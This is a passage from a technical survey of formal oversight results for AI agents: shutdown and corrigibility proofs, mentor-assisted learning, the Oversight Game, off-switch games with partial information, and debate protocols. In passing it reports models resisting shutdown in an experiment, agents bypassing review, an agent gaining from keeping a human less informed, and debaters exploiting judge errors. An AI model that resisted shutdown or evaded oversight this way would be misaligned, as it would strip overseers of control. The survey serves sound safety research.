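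In the same model, perfecting the agent would leave most of the risk in place. If half the commands are harmful and the engineer misses 5% of those, 2.5% of all commands are harmful ones that she approves. The agent's own failures add at most 0.7 percentage points in the example above.

### Obedience only in some circumstances

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the right shutdown behavior depends on the circumstances. Thorstad's version of the problem is to design an agent that shuts down on request in circumstances C, doesn't try to prevent requests in C, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, C covers situations where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

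Narrowing the duty this way could avoid some of the losses from human error. In the previous section's example, the worst outcome was a loss of 30, and deferring to an engineer who was right 95% of the time lost 0.21 per command. An agent could skip asking the engineer in such cases and still defer when the possible loss was 3,000.

But someone has to recognize that C applies. An agent that decides for itself may wrongly conclude that nothing serious is at stake, as in Carey's example of the sign error. Thorstad suggests that the request itself is evidence, since a human who asks an agent to stop may have seen a disaster coming. The strength of that evidence depends on how often she asks needlessly. Suppose one command in 10,000 would be disastrous, and the engineer stops 95% of those and 5% of the rest. After a stop request, the chance of disaster is about 0.19%. If a disaster means a loss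 of 3,000 and any other outcome a gain of 10, the expected value of continuing is about 4, so an agent that relied on this evidence would ignore her. Assuming that the human is vigilant doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't limit how often she asks needlessly.

Thorstad also doubts that current evidence shows that agents are hard to shut down when it matters. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three of 13 models resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs while solving math problems. No serious harm was at stake, and researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

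### Why prove deference at all

A proof of obedience may seem worth little if obedience doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also mentions a result by Milli and colleagues that strict obedience to an imperfect human can leave her worse off.

The reply is that designers can't count on the agent having a good model. Soares and colleagues expect programmers to get complex goals wrong on the first try, and an agent with the wrong goals has a reason to resist correction. Deference also makes it worthwhile to improve oversight, since better training or a second reviewer changes nothing if the agent bypasses the engineer. If it waits for her, halving her miss rate halves the expected loss from harmful commands. Designers can also prove that an agent waits without first writing down what people value, whereas a proof that the agent benefits people has to refer to those values.

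This is a good reason to want such proofs, but it assumes that people will have time to notice a mistake and correct it. Holtman warns that people might not survive the discovery of a loophole in the agent's goals, and recommends making those goals as safe as possible even when the agent is corrigible. In the calculation above, safer goals lower q, which raises the tolerable miss rate.

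## Asking for help from an overseer who knows less

The corrigible agents in the previous section show every command to a person. An agent that runs ten million commands can't do that without overwhelming its reviewers, so in some proofs the agent decides when to ask. The person then protects only against the dangers the agent asks about, and only if she knows enough to answer well.

### Learning from a mentor

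In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that tries to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

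The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T rounds minus the agent's chance. The goal is for both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

In general, no algorithm can do this. If the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks to zero, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe. Suppose a database agent handles a million commands of 10,000 unrelated kinds. For each kind, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000. With 1,000 questions, the agent can learn the safe action for at most a tenth of the kinds. It guesses wrong on about 450,000 of the other commands, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−11.25), or about one in 77,000.

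Two assumptions make the goal achievable. The mentor's policy must come from a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn. It must also satisfy local generalization, meaning her advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, if the agent is in situation x and uses her answer for x′ instead of her answer for x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

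The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a check for unfamiliar situations. The learning method proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If none is close enough, the agent asks the mentor for help. Otherwise it usually takes the proposed action, but sometimes asks at random to keep learning. The learning method limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the distance check limits how much risk each departure adds. If n numbers describe a situation, then over T time steps, regret shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows roughly like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

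*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards, in Markov decision processes where some actions are irreversible. Suppose one action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever. An agent that can only experiment may lock itself into low rewards on its first try, but asking the mentor once would tell it which action to take. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus what the agent earns, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps accumulating regret.

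In this setting, regret and the number of questions both grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so both become negligible per step eventually, but this can take a very long time. Ignoring constants, an agent with n = 1 asks in about 3% of its first million steps. With n = 10 it asks in 53% of them, and getting down to 1% would take 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

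### What the mentor has to be like

Neither theorem requires a perfect mentor, but both compare the agent's performance with hers. If the mentor would probably cause a catastrophe within 1,000 rounds, an agent with zero regret probably would too. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is "almost always safe", and that it may be better to abandon an application without one.

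The mentor's policy is also fixed. She answers the same question the same way however often the agent asks it, and the agent always gets her answer before it has to act. These assumptions rule out the fatigue and delays discussed earlier, unless the modeller adds them to the description of the situation.

The local generalization assumption restricts the mentor's mistakes further. If she wrongly approves one deletion but correctly refuses several almost identical ones, copying those refusals would be much safer than following her approval, and this violates the assumption. So the theorems can cover a mentor who is wrong about a whole region of similar cases, provided the harm from her errors shrinks toward the region's edges, but they don't cover an isolated serious mistake. After such a mistake, the algorithm records the wrong action as familiar and may repeat it in similar situations without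 asking.

The assumption also depends on how the agent measures similarity. Commands that delete "orders" and "orders_test" differ by a few characters, but only the first destroys live data, so a suitable measure has to place them far apart. Plaut and colleagues don't require the agent to know the full measure, but they do require it to be able to compute distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

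Other research on algorithms that receive advice includes errors as a separate part of the model. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (2026) lists versions in which the advice is fully trustworthy, contains random noise or may come from an adversary. The mentor theorems have no such error term, so we can't simply insert an engineer's error rate into them.

Assuming more about the mentor can lead to a stronger conclusion. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. If there are finitely many states and hypotheses about the environment, the agent can eventually do as well as possible, even if the mentor doesn't.

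If no mentor is available, the agent may still be able to abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either follow an existing policy or abstain, which always has a value of zero. Acting has a limited upside and an unlimited downside, but its value changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. When situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm brings average regret to zero by experimenting only in situations close to familiar ones. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee this. Abstaining can replace the mentor only because it is assumed to be harmless, like the safe defaults discussed earlier.

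### The Oversight Game

A mentor answers every question, but a busy engineer may approve a request without looking at it. The Oversight Game of Overman and Bayati therefore gives the human a choice too. A fixed base policy proposes an action. The agent then chooses to play (act on its own) or ask, and at the same time the human chooses to trust or oversee.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
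| Agent plays | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
| Agent asks | The proposed action runs | The oversight operator decides |

The corrector in this model is the oversight operator, which can keep the proposed action, replace it or shut the system down. The human can't override an agent that acts without asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what makes an agent defer voluntarily.

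Under their local alignment theorem, if an agent switches from asking to acting without asking in one state, and the switch doesn't make the agent worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either. The theorem assumes a Markov potential game, in which both players share a function called the potential. When either player changes policy alone, that player's value changes by exactly as much as the potential. Each player's value is therefore the potential plus a term that depends only on the other player's policy.

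Suppose playing instead of asking raises the agent's value by 3. The agent's private term depends only on the human's policy, which hasn't changed, so the potential must have risen by 3. The human's value rises by 3 plus any change in her private term. Overman and Bayati's ask-burden assumption is that her private term doesn't fall when the agent asks less. The assumption would fail if, for example, she valued the questions for what they taught her. If her private term fell by 5, she would lose 2 overall.

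The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward. The theorem is then almost trivial, because anything that helps one player helps the other. If the rewards differ by a private amount of up to κ per step for each player, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 200.

The theorem also compares playing to asking this particular human. If she oversees but never corrects anything, her answers add nothing and each question carries a penalty, so both players do better if the agent stops asking. The theorem therefore holds even though every unsafe proposal runs.

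### When a safe pair of policies exists

Overman and Bayati's second main theorem concerns safety, and it applies only if at least one pair of policies never executes an unsafe action. Both players receive the same reward, which subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action and a cost for each question and each step the human oversees. Among the safe pairs, one has the lowest expected oversight cost, and neither player can lower that cost by changing policy alone without giving up safety. The proof is short because safe pairs never incur the penalty and differ only in their oversight costs.

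If the base policy sometimes proposes an unsafe action in a state on the path, a safe pair must always ask and oversee in that state, because the proposal runs unchanged in the other three cells of the table above. This condition therefore requires the operator to turn every unsafe proposal there into a safe action or a shutdown, with probability 1. The players can avoid a dangerous state, but only by invoking the operator earlier, so they depend on its answer in that earlier state instead.

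Conversely, if the operator is a projection, asking and overseeing at every step is safe. Assuming that a safe pair exists is therefore close to assuming that the operator is a projection wherever the path requires one. The engineer from the first section fails to correct 16.2% of unsafe proposals. If a task includes two unsafe proposals that she can't avoid, even constant oversight leaves a 30% chance of a violation.

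Overman and Bayati also prove a version for a finite penalty. It again requires a safe pair, and it assumes that every unsafe pair leads to a violation with probability at least η. If asking and overseeing each lower the payoff by 0.1, γ is 0.99 and η is 0.01, the penalty has to exceed 2,000. But the proof applies the full penalty whenever the violation happens, while the game discounts later steps. A violation at step 500 incurs only 0.7% of the penalty, so the stated threshold can be too low.

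A separate theorem limits how much oversight can harm performance on the original task. If no correction loses more than ε compared with continuing under the base policy, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10. This theorem requires the overseer's replacements to be nearly as good for the task as the agent's own choices, which is difficult for someone who knows less than the agent.

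### Experiments with simulated overseers

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a 10 × 12 grid. They trained a base policy to reach a goal, then placed lava at three points on its route. The simulated overseer could recognize lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so the operator picked a random action that avoided immediate danger. During training, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps on which the agent and the overseer each intervened fell from about half to 28.2%.

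They also gave the players different penalties, 0.05 to the agent for asking and 0.5 to the human for overseeing. The agent then asked on about 40% of steps and the human oversaw about 32%, still without violations. This is better than the theory guarantees, because the allowance of 200 calculated above for this experiment is four times the penalty for stepping into lava.

The second test used 144 scenarios based on ToolEmu, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools such as email and payment services. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say when the access should end. Two language models with 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human, and Overman and Bayati trained them separately. The table gives averages over ten training runs:

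| | Risky states | Safe states |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| Simulated human oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

These results show that two learners can coordinate on when to use oversight. Both experiments made the operator safe by design, so they don't measure how well the oversight works. If the operator on the grid chose lava in 5% of corrections, a route with three dangerous corrections would have a 14% violation rate, about the same as before training.

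The tool-use test also made the overseer's job easier in other ways. The prompts told both models to intervene when an action was risky or the task was ambiguous, and they did so in about 85% of risky states at the start. Both models read the same description of each situation, so the overseer never lacked information that the agent had. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real human overseers to future work.

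### A rational human with missing information

In the basic off-switch game, the agent has no reason to avoid the decision of a perfectly rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that this result depends on what the human knows. In its version, the human and the agent still want the same outcome, but each sees only part of the situation.

In one example, the agent writes code to delete files on a computer that is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The code is also equally likely to be legacy or modern. The human knows the version, and the agent knows the type of code. Legacy code gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0. Modern code loses 5 on version 1.0 and gains 5 on version 2.0.

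If the agent always waits for approval, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. The agent can raise this to 1.75 by running legacy code immediately and waiting only when the code is modern, because it then gains 3 from legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would have refused.

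If the agent could tell her which kind of code it had written, she could decide correctly every time. The average would be 2, and the agent could always wait. More generally, always waiting is optimal if the agent's information adds nothing to the human's, or if the agent can send her everything it has observed. A more limited channel doesn't ensure this, and the paper proves that letting the agent send more messages can even make it wait less.

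Giving the human more information can also make the agent wait less. Suppose there are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, A and B:

| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human sees only the first digit of the version. She refuses on 1.0 and 1.1, where the code is worth −0.75 on average, and approves on 2.0. The agent then does best by waiting for her decision with both types of code, which is worth 1 on average. If the agent ran code A without asking, it would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1.

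Now suppose she sees the full version number. She still refuses on 1.0, but she approves on 1.1, where the code is worth 0.5 on average. Code A would therefore run on 1.1 even if the agent waited, so running it immediately no longer adds a loss there and still gains 1 on 1.0. The best plan is to run code A immediately and wait only with code B. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

This change leaves the human better off on average, but it is worse by the standard of a safety proof that bounds the probability of harm. When she saw only the first digit of the version number, no harmful code ran. When she sees the full number, code A runs on version 1.1 and causes a loss. She now faces a one in six chance of harm, even though she is perfectly rational and better informed.

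The human in this example doesn't need to infer anything from the agent's decision to wait. In other cases, ignoring what a request implies can lead to worse outcomes. The paper proves that giving more information to a human who ignores these implications can lower the average payoff, which could give the agent a reason to keep her less informed. All these results concern a single round in which asking carries no penalty, and the paper leaves open how often such cases arise in practice.

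### A request that carries information

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, combines the choices in the Oversight Game with missing information on both sides. For example, a warehouse operator with no background in robotics supervises a robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a top shelf. The robot's sensors can show whether a shelf bracket is about to give way, but she can't see this from the floor. She knows how much she values speed and safety, but the robot doesn't.

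The grasp is worth +430 to her on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if the bracket is failing, mainly because the stack then has a 70% chance of toppling. She puts the chance of a failing bracket at 0.30, so she expects 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49 and lets the robot proceed.

Suppose the bracket is failing and the robot has detected this. Asking reduces the payoff by 100. If the operator treats a request as routine, she will keep her estimate of +49 and approve the grasp. The robot gains nothing by asking, so it goes ahead without asking, with an expected loss of 840, even though it shares her objective and she has made no error given what she knows.

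Whether the robot asks depends on two thresholds:

- The first applies to q, the operator's estimate of the chance of a hazard. If requests tell her nothing, she intervenes only when q is above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. Her estimate of 0.30 is just below this.
- The second applies to b, the robot's estimate of the chance that she would object to the hazardous grasp. The alternative is that she values speed so highly that she would accept it. Asking can prevent a loss of 840 at a cost of 100, so it is worthwhile when b is above 100/840, or about 0.12. In the example, b is 0.5.

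When b is above 0.12 and q is at or below 0.34, the robot knows about a harm that a shutdown would prevent, but nobody prevents it. Tong calls this region a "slab" of avoidable harm.

The robot can inform the operator of a hazard by asking for help, if both understand that it asks only when it has detected one. A request then raises her estimate of the hazard from 0.30 to 1, which lowers the expected value of the grasp from +49 to −840. She stops the grasp if she is the type who objects. Her initial estimate no longer affects whether asking is worthwhile. Compared with never asking, the average gain is 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per round.

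In Tong's model, the operator always selects the best correction given her beliefs, so the harm comes entirely from what she doesn't know. We can add a chance of error by supposing that an operator who would object to the hazard acts on a request with probability p. Asking is then worthwhile when 0.5 × p × 840 exceeds 100, or when p is above 24%, so the robot has a reason to ask even if she isn't very reliable. But if she fails as often as the engineer from the first section, 16.2% of the hazardous grasps she would want to stop still go ahead.

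False alarms weaken the request in a different way. With a hazard probability of 0.30, she would still be right to stop the grasp after a request even if the robot also asked before 80% of its safe grasps, because her initial estimate is already close to the threshold of 0.34. If only 1% of grasps were hazardous, she would be right to ignore a request if the robot also asked before more than about 2% of the safe ones, because the chance of a hazard after a request would then be below 0.34. A robot that asks whenever it is slightly unsure could easily exceed this limit.

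An operator who ignores requests can still learn from accidents. Tong proves that if the same kind of hazard persists and the robot keeps acting, she will eventually become suspicious enough to intervene. The expected number of rounds is at least L/η, where L is the distance in log-odds between her starting estimate and the threshold, and η is the average evidence per round. In the warehouse, 90% of hazardous grasps cause a visible accident, so she usually learns after the first. Learning can take much longer when the evidence is subtler. If her starting estimate is 1% and η is 0.05, the robot will take at least 79 harmful actions on average before she intervenes.

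Requests can speed this up even if the operator is slow to react to them. In another version, she takes a request into account only from the following round. The first hazardous grasp goes ahead, but she then knows about the hazard and can stop the rest. With a discount factor of 0.9, asking in every hazardous round is better than never asking if b is above about 0.13. This threshold is slightly higher than before because the benefit comes a round later. That delay makes requests too late to prevent the irreparable harms that Plaut and colleagues study.

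## Debate proofs that treat human judgement as an oracle

The warehouse operator in the previous section could choose well once she understood the robot's request, but sometimes a person has all the information and still can't judge it. If the database agent rewrites 50,000 lines of the company's software, the engineer may read the whole change and be unable to tell whether it is safe. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback on work that people lack the time or skill to judge directly.

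Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as one solution in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer until they reach a point small enough for a person to decide, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that refuting a false claim is easier than defending one, so that both systems learn to be honest.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large code change. One system, the proposer, writes the code, and another, the critic, looks for flaws. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The critic then disputes one step, where the function calls a software library, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge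 now only has to look up the version number.

Her task is now much easier, but the outcome depends entirely on it. If she mistakenly looks up the version on the test server, training may reward the wrong system.

### The human oracle

Proofs about debate represent the judge as an oracle, O, which takes a question and returns yes or no. The oracle is a black box, so the other parties can ask it questions but can't see how it reaches its answers. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), a real person answers queries from the program that runs the debate, while the AI system answers a debater's queries by predicting what a person would say. Only the program's queries take up human time, so the aim is to prove theorems that need few of them.

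A debate protocol should be complete and sound. Completeness means that a proposer with a correct claim usually wins if it follows the protocol, whatever the critic does. Soundness means that a critic who follows the protocol usually wins if the claim is false.

The proofs define the correct answer to a question as the one that a long computation, M, would return if it queried the human judge, treated as an oracle, about every relevant detail. If the judge is an engineer who would say that the production system runs version 2, the proof treats that as true.

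Treating the human judge as a black box also explains the need for two debaters. In a classical interactive proof, one powerful but untrusted system convinces a much weaker verifier that it has carried out a computation correctly. The best-known theorems rewrite the computation as algebra, which requires its code, and nobody has the code for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these theorems are false when the computation can consult a black box. They recover efficient verification by making two systems compete.

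### When the judge's answers are random

Doubly-efficient debate is meant to limit the work of both the debaters and the judge. A debater arguing for the right answer should need little more computation than solving the problem requires. The number of questions for the judge shouldn't grow with the length of the argument.

In the simplest version, the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. The proposer writes out its whole argument, the critic names one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge's fixed answer for each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that she is right about every step is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. A critic that can predict her mistakes will almost always find a step on which a truthful proposer would lose. This isn't a failure under the theorem, because a proposer that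 follows the protocol writes down the judge's answers, including the wrong ones.

In a second version, the judge answers yes to each question with some probability, independently each time. The proposer states this probability for every step, and random numbers from both debaters determine the step's outcome. If the critic disputes a stated probability, the judge answers that question many times, and the proposer wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to the stated probability.

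Repetition reduces random error. If the judge answers a question wrongly 30% of the time, the majority of 21 independent answers is wrong 2.6% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about 0.001% of the time. But if the judge is looking at the wrong server, all 101 answers will be wrong.

Asking different people may not help either. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in students. The proposer leaves out one study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. The proposer wins if close to three-quarters of the raters report such a flaw, even if the study is sound and those raters share a misconception about statistics, because the stated probability was about the raters' judgements.

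Small errors can also add up. Suppose a claim passes only if the judge says yes to all of 1,000 questions. If her chance of saying yes to each question falls from 100% to 99.9%, the claim's chance of passing falls to 37%. The theorem therefore requires M to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability that M outputs yes changes by at most Kδ. Here K is 1,000. If M instead takes the majority of 1,000 answers, each with a 90% chance of being yes, K is below 2.5, because her chance of saying yes would have to fall by about 40 percentage points before the majority was in doubt.

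The number of questions the judge must answer grows with K², so debate saves her time only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. Even at K = 1, the protocol as printed asks her the disputed question about 20 million times. Far fewer repetitions would probably be enough, but the protocol tests the stated probability to within 1/600, and reducing the standard error to that level can take 90,000 answers.

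The Lipschitz condition gives no protection when the judge is always wrong about some question. Her chance of answering it correctly is 0% instead of 100%, so δ is 1. The bound then permits any change in the outcome, whether K is 2.5 or 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle answers some subset of questions wrongly.

### Arguments that branch

Doubly-efficient debate requires the proposer to write out the entire argument. This becomes impractical if each claim rests on hundreds of others, which rest on hundreds more. In recursive debate, the proposer splits a claim into sub-claims, the critic picks one, and they repeat the process on that sub-claim alone.

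A dishonest proposer can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose a large number is the product of two primes, and the proposer claims that it is prime. The proposer splits the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both systems can quickly confirm that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor may be infeasible, so the critic doesn't know which range to challenge.

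In prover-estimator debate, the critic instead assigns a probability to each sub-claim, and the proposer must show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If neither side can find the flaw, the critic wins. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues first published this protocol in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in its main theorem. To win, an honest proposer needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities. The soundness guarantee holds on average over many questions, and the critic's winning strategy depends on the proposer's strategy.

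Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove the last two limitations for the same class of problems. Their protocol works on each individual question, and each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. It proceeds as follows:

1. The proposer splits its claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. A rule fixed in advance, such as a majority vote, must turn these answers into the original claim, or the proposer loses.
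2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to the answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, ρ, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise the critic picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. The proposer then has to defend its answer to that sub-claim in the same way.
4. After d levels, the judge answers the question that remains. The proposer wins if its answer matches hers.

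Sensitivity here means fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. The critic gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. The critic uses weights that achieve this minimum and picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total.

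Suppose the original claim is that most of 600 papers support a statistical method, and the proposer says that 400 of them do. If the original claim is false, at least 100 of those 400 answers must be wrong. The critic gives each of the 400 papers a weight of 1/100 and the other papers a weight of zero, so the weights sum to 4. A random pick from the 400 then has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a wrong answer.

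The same argument works for any rule. If the original claim is false, correcting the proposer's false answers would change the conclusion, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights sum to at least 1, and the weights of all answers sum to at most ρ, so the critic picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The critic can do this using only the structure of the argument, without identifying which answers are false.

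If the proposer had said that 301 of the 600 papers support the method, one wrong answer would overturn the majority and the sensitivity would be 301. With a limit of 4, the proposer would lose even if its count were right. It would also lose with the argument about prime numbers if that argument used more than four ranges, because a factor in any one range refutes the argument. Li, Xun and colleagues consider this restriction natural, since an argument made of imprecise human judgements shouldn't depend on every one of them.

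At each level, a false answer leads to another false answer with a chance of at least 1/ρ. After d levels, the judge therefore sees a false answer with a chance of at least 1/ρ^d. An honest proposer never loses in this model, so a single loss in repeated debates is enough to reject the claim. With ρ = 4 and 600 sub-claims at each step, the numbers are:

| Levels | Chance of catching a false claim in one debate | Debates needed for a 99% chance | Final questions in the full argument |
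|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 17 | 600 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 293 | 216 million |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | about 4,700 | 78 trillion |

Each debate puts at most one question to the judge. At three levels, 293 answers replace 216 million.

Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better while treating the judge as a black box. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different, a checker that is right 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d answers from the judge. With ρ = 4, that is 52 answers at three levels and 820 at five. A checker that asks fewer questions will rarely look at some set of answers that could overturn the conclusion, so it will usually miss a change to those answers. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and has help from an honest critic. A protocol could get below it only by assuming something about how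 the judge's answers relate to one another.

### False sub-claims and wrong judges

The theorem gives the rate at which the protocol catches the proposer's false answers. The judge decides what counts as false, so the theorem doesn't cover what happens when she makes mistakes.

Random mistakes mainly hurt an honest proposer. If the judge rejects a correct final answer 1% of the time, an honest proposer wins all 293 debates only about 5% of the time. Asking the judge each final question several times would largely fix this. But if she consistently accepts papers that misuse a certain test, the proposer can count those papers as support and win whenever the critic picks one.

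A majority vote offers some protection from her consistent mistakes. If 400 papers really support the method, she can misjudge any 99 of them without changing the result. This protection weakens as the argument gets deeper. With three levels, overturning a claim at the lowest level takes 100 wrong answers, overturning one at the next takes 100 × 100, and overturning the original claim takes a million. A million is less than 0.5% of the 216 million final questions, so a judge who is right about 99.5% of them can still produce the wrong conclusion if her mistakes are in the worst places.

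*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) directly assumes that the computation tolerates some wrong answers, and needs only one AI system. It calls a computation robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. To support a false output, the system must misreport more than that fraction of the answers, so a verifier can check a random sample. If ε is 1%, 300 checks find a wrong answer about 95% of the time. The full protocol is more complicated because later questions can depend on earlier answers.

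Here the tolerance does cover the judge's errors. If she is wrong on at most 1% of the questions in the computation, the output is the same as with a perfect judge. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people.

Extra answers help only if they don't repeat the same mistake. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that human biases are highly correlated over time and between judges. If everyone on a panel learned the same wrong rule about a statistical test, enlarging the panel doesn't help. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI systems, which may make more similar errors than human researchers do because the systems share training data and weights.

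### A judge who is wrong in unknown places

A systematic error is a mistake the judge makes repeatedly on the same kind of question. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible causes, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues study another in *Confirmation Bias*.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to make debate withstand some of these errors. Elsewhere, Irving splits the safety of debate into two questions. The first is whether the full computation would be safe if it explored every branch, allowing for small disturbances. The second is whether training by debate produces the same result as that computation. The theorems above address the second question, but a biased judge can make the full computation unsafe.

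Irving's model assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. An extra rule in the debate lets the critic choose any set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total, and replace the judge's answers to them with whatever it likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win if and only if it has an argument that survives errors on any ε-fraction of questions. This protects against false claims that look true because of the judge's mistakes. Those mistakes cover at most an ε-fraction of the questions, so the critic can defeat such a claim by selecting exactly those questions and replacing the wrong answers with the right ones.

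The critic can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so some true claims lose. Suppose the only questions are about the 600 papers, of which 400 support the method. If ε is 10%, the critic can change 60 answers, which leaves 340 in favor, and the proposer still wins. If ε is 20%, the critic can change 120, which leaves 280, and the proposer loses. A claim that requires every sub-claim to be true loses if the critic can change even one answer.

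The result is less clear for real systems, whose computing power is limited. The critic has to describe the set of questions it wants to change in a form it can compute. It could easily describe "all papers that misuse this test", but the judge's mistakes may follow no simple pattern. Irving thinks something meaningful can probably still be proved in this case, but isn't confident.

The set is also far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic before the debate starts and asking this copy, one question at a time, whether to reject the judge's answer. The protocol would sample questions to check that the copy doesn't reject too many. But the copy would need to work out which answers matter in a debate that hasn't happened yet, which could be very hard. UK AISI lists a related open problem, which is whether the critic in prover-estimator debate could block questions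 that exploit human bias.

### Ordinary questions and debate questions

An error rate is measured over a distribution of questions, and Irving distinguishes two such distributions. The natural distribution might be the questions that people normally receive. The induced distribution consists of the questions that trained debaters put to the judge.

Suppose the judge is always wrong on a particular 1% of ordinary questions and always right on the rest. If the debaters make those questions 50 times as common, so that they make up half of what she is asked in debates, half of her answers there will be wrong.

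In general, if debate makes no question more than r times as common as in ordinary work, the judge's error rate in debates is at most rε. With ε at 1% and r at 50, the bound is 50%. A proof could use this bound if r were small, but training can increase r. A proposer with a false claim wins whenever the debate ends on a question that the judge gets wrong in its favor. Training therefore rewards it for steering debates toward such questions, the same kind of incentive that the Atari agent had when it found a new way to die.

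*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a similar effect when people review research by AI systems. Training discourages the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

Developers can observe the induced distribution by recording which questions the trained debaters ask. They could then have experts recheck a sample of the judge's answers. The resulting error rate would apply to those debaters, and further training could change it.

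### Where the error rate comes from

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known right answer to compare with the judge's. Irving's reply offers two partial solutions:

- **Spend more on some answers.** A larger team with more expertise and more time can sometimes answer more accurately, and developers can compare the judge's answers with the team's. They also have to know the distribution of questions, which Irving says is hard.
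- **Set ε by what the work can bear.** Developers raise ε until debate stops making progress on the task, then lower it a little. Irving concedes that this option "isn't amazing".

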